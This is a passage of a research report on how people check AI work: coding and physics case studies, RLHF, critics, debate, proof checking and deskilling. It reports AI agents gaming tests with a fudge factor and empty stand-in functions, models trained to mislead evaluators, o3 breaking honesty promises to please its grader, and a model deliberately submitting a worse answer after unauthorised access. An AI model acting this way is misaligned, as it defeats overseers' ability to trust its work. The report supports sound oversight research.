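Experts can save time by checking for signs that an analysis has gone wrong. The laboratory's lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, looks at a plot of a walking fly's left and right front legs. The legs should alternate, so if the two lines don't move in opposition, something is wrong. But this check can miss other errors. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot would still look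 plausible. Passi and Singh list four components of effective oversight: observation, control, intervention and knowledge, which includes knowing where a system is likely to fail.

The laboratory was looking for failures on tasks whose answers it already knew, and the report doesn't give their frequency. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) gives counts from a single project. A physicist supervised Claude Code for 12 working days as it wrote a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. Tests compared the program's output with an established program's output. Of 15 recorded problems, Claude Code solved ten by itself using the tests and two more with a hint from the physicist. The other three required the physicist's judgement.

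The agent spent 33 of its 57 sessions adjusting numbers within a design that could never have worked. The design treated a blurring effect as equal in all directions, when it depends on the angle from which astronomers observe the galaxies. Each adjustment improved one result and worsened another. The physicist asked the agent to reconsider the design, but it kept adjusting the numbers instead. It recognised the right approach only when the physicist named the missing effect, and it then rebuilt that part of the program in a single session.

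A small mismatch remained, so the agent searched for a correction factor that would make every test pass, and settled on 0.27. When the physicist asked what this number represented in the theory, the answer was nothing. It worked only for the values used in the tests and would have given wrong predictions for other values. The project's written rules had banned "fudge factors" from the start, but the agent had treated the number as an ordinary parameter of the formula. The correct fix took three lines of code and needed no adjustable number.

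Tests were therefore enough for most of the problems, but not for an agent that could adjust its work until the tests passed. Nguyen notes that the physicist stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the project can't show how often a supervisor's intuition would have misled an agent that was making progress.

### An error that passed peer review

Journals try to catch errors by sending articles to other experts before publication. In late 2025, *Physics Letters B* accepted an article by Stephen Hsu of Michigan State University whose main idea had come from GPT-5. Hsu explains in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that he had some AI models generate steps and others check them. In the article, *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2025), he writes that he "has checked all aspects of the paper".

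In nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics, unlike the ordinary version, the equation that governs a system depends on the system's current state. The article is about whether such theories can be compatible with relativity. GPT-5 suggested testing this by moving time forward slightly in one region and then in a distant one, and checking whether the order changes the result. Under relativity it shouldn't, because observers can disagree about which of two distant events happened first.

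Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, argues in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that this test detects the wrong property. The test accepts theories in which the equation at each point uses only quantities at that point and rejects theories that link distant points, whether or not they are nonlinear. Oppenheim points out that Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski identified the real obstacle about 35 years earlier.

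That obstacle is entanglement. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one of two entangled particles whose spins are always opposite. A nonlinear theory adds a term to the equation for Bob's particle, proportional to its average spin. At first the average is zero, so the term has no effect. If Alice then measures her particle and finds its spin is up, Bob's must be down. Its average spin becomes −1, and the term takes effect immediately, however far away Bob is. GPT-5's test doesn't account for measurements like Alice's, so this theory passes it.

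The article acknowledges that the simplest nonlinear theories pass the test, but argues that they ultimately fail because nonlinear evolution undermines an assumption the test relies on. Oppenheim calls that step unwarranted. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, also concludes that the article's central claim is incorrect, but on partly different grounds. Diósi holds that these theories satisfy the condition the test examines and that their trouble with faster-than-light influence has another cause. *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) likewise says the claim that nonlinear theories typically fail this condition has been rebutted. Hsu replied to Oppenheim online that the new conditions might be "more powerful than you think".

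Oppenheim didn't spot the main flaw straight away either. In a blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he first wrote that the article was unnecessary but that he had no reason to think it was wrong. Two days later he added that, on closer inspection, the test was the wrong one. Since a specialist writing a public criticism missed the flaw at first, it isn't surprising that the journal's reviewers missed it too. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also missed it until Oppenheim prompted them.

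Hsu and Schwartz were both experts in their subjects, and each used several models to check the work. Schwartz could also compare Claude's calculation with simulations and known results. But checking the algebra in Hsu's article could not reveal that the test addressed a different question, because somebody had to ask what the test measured.

Reviewers also approve flawed articles that people write without AI, so one case can't show that AI-assisted errors are more likely to get through. According to the article's acknowledgements, Hsu used AI mainly to check results, format the text and explore related work, so a reviewer who relied on them wouldn't have known that the central idea came from GPT-5.

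### Software too large to read

Some work is too long for anyone to read in full. Bun is a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors Bun had been having. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the agents translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, with about 64 agents working at once at the peak. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model for much of the work.

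The translation added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, reading them would take one person about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. Sumner instead divided the checking among himself, other AI agents and automatic tools.

| Who or what did the checking | What they checked |
|---|---|
| Sumner | The translation rules, many of the agents' outputs, and a large but unstated amount of the code, compared side by side with the original |
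| Claude reviewers | Every change, with at least two reviewers for each |
| The Rust compiler | All the code, for type errors and many memory errors |
| Bun's existing tests | The program's behaviour, with more than a million individual checks on each operating system |

People therefore checked the process and part of the code, while tests provided most of the evidence that the program worked. The tests were unusually good evidence because they already existed and were written in a different language, so the team could run the same tests on the old and new versions. Before merging the new code, Sumner confirmed that the tests were running, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any of them.

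The agents still took shortcuts. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. They also began writing suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the Claude reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behaviour stopped within hours. Because he recognised the pattern, he could fix the problem without reading every line.

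Some errors got past all these checks. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation and broke after it, and says the team has fixed them all. One came from an assertion, a check that programmers write into their code, which also contained a step the program needed. Zig runs the code inside an assertion in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent that the agents used leaves it out of the version that users receive. The step was therefore skipped, and a feature for updating web pages during development broke for some users. The Zig and Rust lines look almost the same, so a person comparing them could easily have missed the difference.

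A careful reader would have had a better chance of catching another regression. The agents had used 64 where the original program used 2,048, and a comment in the code marked the new value as temporary. The change cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The tests still passed, presumably because none of them used enough files, but some users' projects exceeded the limit.

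Early results were good overall. The cloud company Prisma reported in June 2026 that the Rust version had behaved better in its service than the stable Zig release. It added that people still needed to review the translated code and that the team should rework the awkward parts in pieces small enough for a person to understand. *Bun 1.4* (2026) announced the first stable release of the Rust version on 20 August. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely Orosz concludes that a similar project would need an engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust set of tests.

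Since the translation, AI has taken over even more of the work on Bun. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a critical account by Piirainen, a developer who uses Bun, counts 15,800 changes by the project's AI bot in one month and 790 by Sumner. It also quotes Sumner as saying that most proposed changes now come from "Claude prompting Claude". These figures don't show how carefully people review the changes. The translation had a clear standard of correctness, since the new program was supposed to behave like the old one. But a new feature has no earlier version to match, so somebody has to decide what it should do before a test can show whether it works.

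## What happens when the AI knows more than the reviewer?

An expert can still catch the errors of a more knowledgeable AI if checking an answer is easier than producing it, or if the expert can reach the answer independently. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the solution in a minute by looking for repeated digits.

When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a new formula for how gluons, the particles that hold quarks together, scatter off one another, physicists checked it in ways that didn't depend on how the model had found it. According to Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), the physicists worked out the cases with few gluons by hand, and the model found a pattern and guessed a formula for any number. The physicists then checked whether the formula agreed with an established step-by-step method for calculating such results, and with a theorem about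 what happens when one gluon has almost no energy.

Sometimes a reviewer can neither see the pattern an AI has found nor test its claim another way. Suppose an AI reports that 40 blood values, each normal, together indicate an early cancer that no scan can yet detect. A doctor who can't see the pattern and has no other test to run can only compare the AI's claim with their own opinion.

An expert's opinion is a poor check on an AI that is usually right. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that experts with PhDs score about 65% on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, while the leading 2026 model scores about 94%. If the expert's mistakes were independent of the model's, the expert would be right in only about one in ten disagreements. An expert who overruled the model every time they disagreed would raise the error rate from 6% to 35%.

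However, these scores measure how well people answer questions, and checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. A chemist who couldn't have worked out a reaction may still notice that the AI's solution loses a carbon atom halfway through. The gap in scores therefore shows how weak a second opinion would be, but not how many errors an expert could find by examining the work.

### Where AI has overtaken skilled people

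METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a "time horizon". A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

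Models do less well on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and to grade philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful and that the models graded arguments worse than people did. But it says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

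Other evidence fits this pattern. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents inside AI companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to verify, but were much weaker at strategic judgement. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the measures that show faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers.

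AI is therefore furthest ahead of people where its errors are easiest to find, partly because of how companies train it. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it works best where a computer can tell success from failure. This helps reviewers, but it may not last. A company that wants a model to get better at choosing research projects or advising patients has to rely on somebody's judgement of which attempts to reward, and that person can be fooled.

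Measuring how good the models are is also becoming expensive, because METR's method needs skilled people to do the same tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If the tasks had to lengthen as fast as the time horizon, the same exercise a year later would take about ten times as many hours.

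### How training can hide errors

Companies often train models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the company trains the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Raters mark down only the errors they notice, so training tends to remove the obvious errors first.

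Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 30%. Their overall catch rate is 60%. If training removes 40 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, the catch rate falls to 40%, although the reviewers are as skilled as before. The training still helps a little, because the number of errors that get past review falls from 40 to 36.

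Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found a worse result in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Training won the models more approval without making them noticeably more accurate. They trained small language models on two tasks and had people evaluate outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

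The researchers compared how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Expressed as catch rates, the results were:

| Task | What the training rewarded | Catch rate before | Catch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted approval by people judging similar arguments | 59% | 35% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of users of a public chatbot-rating site | 53% | 30% |
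| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 70% | 52% |

Evaluators caught fewer of the trained reading model's errors than they would have by guessing at random between the two possible answers. They used the full three minutes with both the trained and untrained models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the missed errors. The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the evaluators' tests. In one example, its program passed all of those tests but only 27% of the benchmark's own, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program.

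Time pressure explains part of this. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which take most people about 15 minutes to read. The correct answers came from people who had no time limit, so careful checking was possible. The programming result is also less surprising because the researchers rewarded the model only for passing two simple tests. They did this because people in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests. But the reading model learned to mislead people even when the reward came from ordinary chatbot ratings. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the flawed reward was probably the cause.

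Those models are tiny by current standards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what its developers intended or to get high scores from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its outputs. The two are hard to tell apart because they usually lead to the same behaviour.

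To separate the influence of the grader from that of OpenAI's leadership, the researchers changed what the model believed about each. They trained one copy on invented documents implying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership valued honesty, and another copy on documents implying the reverse. They then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

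| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it predicted the grader would reward. The trend was weaker in some other tests, and OpenAI never released these versions. The 87% does not measure how often current products break promises.

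The finding matters to human reviewers because a model can also treat them as graders. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Mythos model, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A reviewer who relied on the score would have seen nothing wrong. Reading the model's reasoning would have helped in that case, but the researchers warn that a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

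### AI critics

A second AI can help the reviewer by acting as a critic. It lists possible flaws in the work, and the reviewer decides whether each one is real. Checking a reported flaw can be easier than finding it. A programmer might never notice that line 412 fails when a list is empty, but can confirm it in seconds after the critic points to the line.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that OpenAI researchers trained to criticise code. The model caught more bugs than paid contractors who reviewed the same code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, so their main contribution was to filter out false alarms.

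More recent results depend heavily on which critic researchers test and how they instruct it. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted 145 errors in research papers and asked two openly available models to review them. With an ordinary request for a review, both models found only a small fraction of the errors. Adding one sentence telling them to verify the paper's content roughly doubled the number they found. Without that sentence, the models weren't using their full ability, but their reviews were fluent enough that a reader could easily have assumed they had checked the details.

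*Beyond Imitation* (2026) presents a critic designed to verify a manuscript by working through it in detail before writing a review. It detected more planted errors than the other systems tested, and researchers who tried it found it useful. But it and the other systems often failed against deliberate attempts to manipulate them. That weakness would be serious if the work came from an AI that had learned to please graders, because the critic is also a grader.

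A critic can also do harm when it misses an error, because the reviewer may search less carefully for errors it hasn't pointed out. Suppose that a reviewer working alone catches 50% of errors. A critic points out 60% of the errors, and the reviewer accepts 90% of these correct criticisms. If the reviewer still catches 50% of the errors that the critic missed, the overall catch rate rises to 74%. If the reviewer relaxes and catches only 10% of them, it rises to 58%. Breast-screening readers found fewer of the cancers that their AI had missed, which suggests that this is a real danger.

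### Debate before a human judge

A lone critic may be wrong, and a reviewer who knows less than the critic may not be able to tell. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and attack each other's arguments, and a human judge decides which is right. If false claims are easier to attack than to defend, the judge may be able to recognise the better case even without being able to work out the answer.

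A debate can also reduce the amount of work the judge has to check. If one step in a 1,000-step proof is wrong, the critic says which half contains the error, and the author defends that half. The critic then says which quarter contains it, and so on. After about ten rounds they are arguing over a single step, which is all the judge has to assess. The critic has to be able to find the error, because the author wins if the critic only suspects that the proof is wrong somewhere.

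*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which models that had read a story debated questions about it in front of people who hadn't. These judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple baseline without debate. But the debaters could quote the story, and the judges could trust the quotations, whereas a debate about a new drug has no such text to settle it.

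Later studies used questions about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate and fell by 1.3% after advice from a single AI. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found a larger gain, from 41% to 58%, though the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The study measured this gain against what the judges believed beforehand, so it doesn't show that debate is better than asking a good model. Weaker AI models that acted as judges had mixed results, and some became less accurate.

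*Confirmation bias* (2025) found in two studies that people who received structured help in judging a model's answers did no better overall than people who simply talked to the model. The paper notes that debate had earlier beaten advice from a single AI in experiments where the adviser argued for the right answer only half the time. Modern models are right far more often, so someone who mostly believes them already does well. The paper reports that there was no known published test in which any such method had helped human judges do better than consulting a modern frontier model.

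The fairer comparison depends on the reviewer's purpose. A student who wants correct answers should care about average accuracy, and a good model's accuracy is hard to improve on. A safety reviewer has to catch the rare cases in which the model is wrong or misleading, and an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time imitates those cases reasonably well. Debate has worked better for protecting against a misleading adviser than for improving on a reliable one.

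*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes 2025 research that compared four kinds of oversight, each set up as a game between a stronger system and a weaker overseer. Every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger, though debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability.

### Breaking work into checkable parts

A reviewer who can't judge a whole piece of work may be able to judge its parts. Someone, often an AI, divides the work into parts that each have a clear purpose. The reviewer checks each part separately, then checks that the parts fit together and that the whole does what the task required.

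In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen et al., 2024), people tried to repair faulty AI-written programs. When a model split the programs into simpler pieces chosen to make repair easier, non-experts solved 33% more problems, worked about three times as fast and matched unassisted experts. The benefit is large, but competition problems come with an exact description of what the program should do, which most work lacks.

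Decomposition can also make very long tasks reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs one disc at a time. With 20 discs, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that got one move in 10,000 wrong would make about 100 errors and have practically no chance of finishing correctly. The researchers had several small AI agents vote on each move, and the system completed the puzzle without a mistake. However, every move in this puzzle follows a known rule. Voting removes random slips, but it would not have helped if the agents had misunderstood the rule in the same way.

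A reviewer can check every part of a project and still miss an error in how the work was divided. Schwartz's physics project began with a plan of 102 smaller tasks, yet its most serious error was in a formula that many of them depended on. The reviewer therefore has to understand the whole project well enough to judge how it was divided, which is difficult when the AI knows more about the subject and also drew up the plan.

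### When the helper makes the same mistake

Critics, debaters and voting agents help most when their mistakes differ from the author's. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 4% of errors get past both. If half of each checker's misses instead come from a shared blind spot, such as a mistake in a widely used textbook, about 11% get past both. A third checker with the same blind spot would lower this only to about 10%, and adding more like it could not bring it below 10%.

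Evidence suggests that models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models picked wrong answers at random, they would agree only a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Schwartz also found that Claude, GPT and Gemini all overlooked the same terms in his calculation.

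Using a different model as the critic helps somewhat. *ACT as Human* (2025), which uses models to label data and flag labels for a person to check, got better results when one model criticised another's labels than when it criticised its own. The paper suggests that models tend to favour their own output. A simulation, a laboratory measurement or a patient's later recovery offers stronger protection than a second model, because its result doesn't depend on what any language model has read.

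### Computer-checked proof

Mathematics has a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in exact symbols. A small program at the core of Lean then tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic and what has already been proved, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The result doesn't depend on the author's honesty or skill, so even an AI that wanted to deceive its reviewer would gain nothing from a persuasive but invalid step.

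In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence used this method on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reported that the startup's research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of a run. The theorem implies that a quantum computer usually can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Scott Aaronson, for whom the conjecture is partly named, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have also worked through and understood it.

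Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is about polynomials, formulas built by adding and multiplying variables. Here each variable takes one of two values, and the result always lies between 0 and 1. The variance, *v*, measures how much the result varies across inputs, and the degree, *d*, is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term. A variable's influence measures how much the result tends to change when that variable alone changes. The conjecture is that some variable always has an influence of at least

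*C* × (*v*/*d*)^*k*

where *C* and *k* are fixed positive numbers. The number of variables, *n*, doesn't appear in this bound, and that is what makes the conjecture hard to prove. The influences of all the variables add up to at least *v*, so one of them must be at least *v*/*n*. If someone writing the formal statement accidentally allowed the bound to depend on *n*, Lean would accept a proof a few lines long, and the proof would be valid. It would also say nothing about the conjecture.

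The reviewer has to read the theorem's statement and definitions, which is usually far less work than reading the proof, and check that the author hasn't added an assumption that makes the theorem easy or empty. An expert who could never have found the proof can do both, so people can still review the work of an AI that is far better than they are at proving theorems.

Few fields outside mathematics have anything like a proof checker, because a proof needs an exact statement of what would count as correct. Engineers can prove that a program meets its specification, but for most programs nobody has written down everything that users expect. Medicine is even less suited to proof, because no set of axioms implies that a particular patient has pneumonia. A doctor learns whether a treatment was right, if at all, from what happens to the patient. In physics, a formally proved result can still be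 wrong about the world if it starts from the wrong equations. Critics of Hsu's article on quantum mechanics objected that its test examined the wrong property, a kind of error that a proof checker would not have caught.

### Can checking keep up?

Optimists argue that reviewers don't have to match the AI, because the tools for checking improve with it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2022 study in which larger models produced work that was harder to criticise but also became better critics. A critic has to find only one fatal flaw in work that has to be right throughout. People already depend on work they could not check line by line. Programmers rarely read the machine code their computers run, because they trust the compiler that produces it and test the finished program. An essay from the Foundation for Science and AI Research, described in Anthropic's article,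 says a scientist should become an "architect of verification" who designs the checks instead of performing every calculation.

Pessimists reply that this works only where good checks exist, and that training rewards a model for getting past whatever checks its developers use. A better critic may catch more errors at first, but if developers train the model against that critic, the errors that remain will be the ones the critic can't detect. The experiments with human judges also give the pessimists some support, since structured help has yet to show a clear advantage over simply consulting a strong model. Some of the most important questions about AI have no quick test, such as whether a research plan is wise or whether a model would behave well when nobody is checking.

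The optimists have the better case in mathematics and in software with thorough tests, where people already rely on results they could not have produced, while the pessimists have it where approval is the only available measure of success. Much of medicine, engineering and science falls in between, because the right answer eventually becomes known, but too late to help the reviewer.

Researchers could test the two positions on old cases. They could give doctors the records of patients whose illness became clear only a year later, together with an AI's early diagnosis, and see whether a critic or a debate helps the doctors tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones. Repeating this with each new generation of models would show whether the help keeps pace with the models' abilities. The researchers would have to use records that were not in the models' training data, since a model trained on the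 outcome would be reproducing it rather than diagnosing the patient.

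## Does working with AI weaken the skill needed to check it?

Working with AI can stop learners from gaining the skill needed to check it, but the evidence that experts lose skill they already have is weak. A radiologist who has used AI for years might no longer be able to spot a tumour that the AI misses, and a trainee who has always used AI might never have learned how. A third radiologist might still be able to spot the tumour but not look for it while the software is running. Retraining could help the first two, but not the third.

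Each problem also calls for different evidence. To show that experts lose skill, researchers would have to test them without AI before and after they adopt it, compare them with similar experts who never adopted it, and find a decline that lasts after the AI is gone. To show that learners never gain the skill, researchers would randomly assign them to learn with or without AI, then test everyone without it. If people keep the skill but stop using it, their performance should fall while the AI is available and recover soon after they lose access to it.

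### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, all of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then, as part of a trial, randomly chose which days to use it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

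Before the AI arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients on days without AI. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

However, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres did 795 procedures in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have hurried because they were busier. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the endoscopists spent inspecting each bowel, and didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come. The study included no centres that carried on without AI through the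 same months, so there was no way to tell whether detection fell there too.

The results on days with AI also suggest that the mix of patients had changed. With the AI switched on, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. If the AI helped at all and nothing else had changed, that figure should have been above 28.4%. The endoscopists may have become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, or there may have been fewer adenomas to find. The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% is also small enough to be chance.

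Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, about 12 points. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the study a "contested first signal" and adds that the endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas as before, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But advanced adenomas are usually larger, so a slightly less skilled endoscopist might still find them and miss the small ones.

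### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The study measured how often each endoscopist found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
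|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. The confidence interval for the experienced endoscopists' final rate runs from about 23% to 31%, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

The trial could have missed a loss of skill for other reasons. The experienced endoscopists did no better with the AI than without it, so perhaps they paid it little attention and never came to depend on it. The measure also left out polyps under 5 mm, which may be the first ones an endoscopist misses as their skill declines. The inexperienced endoscopists had an extra year or more of practice by the final phase, which may have hidden a decline. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer procedures in that phase.

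The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after endoscopists stop using AI. If so, the Polish endoscopists still had their skill but were temporarily not making full use of it. The two studies also used different software and measures, so this explanation is only a guess.

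Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which endoscopists' detection without AI held steady and the best of them kept improving. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a "reassuring signal". But ordinary improvement over three years could have outweighed some harm from the AI.

### Skill that people have but don't use

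There is stronger evidence that people stop using a skill they still have. In the heart-sound experiment described earlier, participants could still recognise the sounds on their own, yet they abandoned many correct answers when the AI disagreed. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was helping them, as though they were waiting for it to point something out.

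Working with AI can weaken people's performance even after the AI is removed, at least briefly. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave 585 people 11 fraction problems. About half could ask an assistant based on GPT-5, which had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The group that had the assistant solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the other group. People who said they had mainly asked the assistant for answers solved 65% and skipped more problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%.

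Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions, so the drop probably reflects less effort. Part of it may also reflect less learning, since the people without AI had just practised on 11 problems. Participants' pay didn't depend on correct answers, so they had less reason to persevere than a doctor treating a patient.

### Programmers learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people who learn with AI end up knowing less. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Most had been programming for at least four years. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, and half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding faults in code, reading code and understanding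 the library's main ideas.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than the 17 those averages imply. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

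The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which are closest to what a reviewer of AI-written code has to do. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors, typically three compared with one, and had to work out what had gone wrong. The researchers hadn't planned to compare types of question, so this result is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

How people used the assistant made a large difference. From screen recordings, the researchers identified six approaches:

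| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% |

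The 12 people who used the first three approaches averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. So people can still learn while using AI if they use it to understand the work. But some of the groups were very small, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones might have scored well anyway.

The experiment lasted about an hour, whereas a profession takes years to learn, but other experiments had similar results. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites studies from several fields in which people who practised with unrestricted AI help did worse on a later test without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was removed, although they may have been weaker at the puzzles to begin with.

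Much less is known about trainees in medicine. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials and finds that AI helps these endoscopists detect more adenomas, but it says the priority for future research is how well they perform without AI after training. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* warns that people who learn ultrasound only with AI may never be able to tell when it is wrong, though it acknowledges that there is no direct evidence that ultrasound operators have lost skill.

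### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

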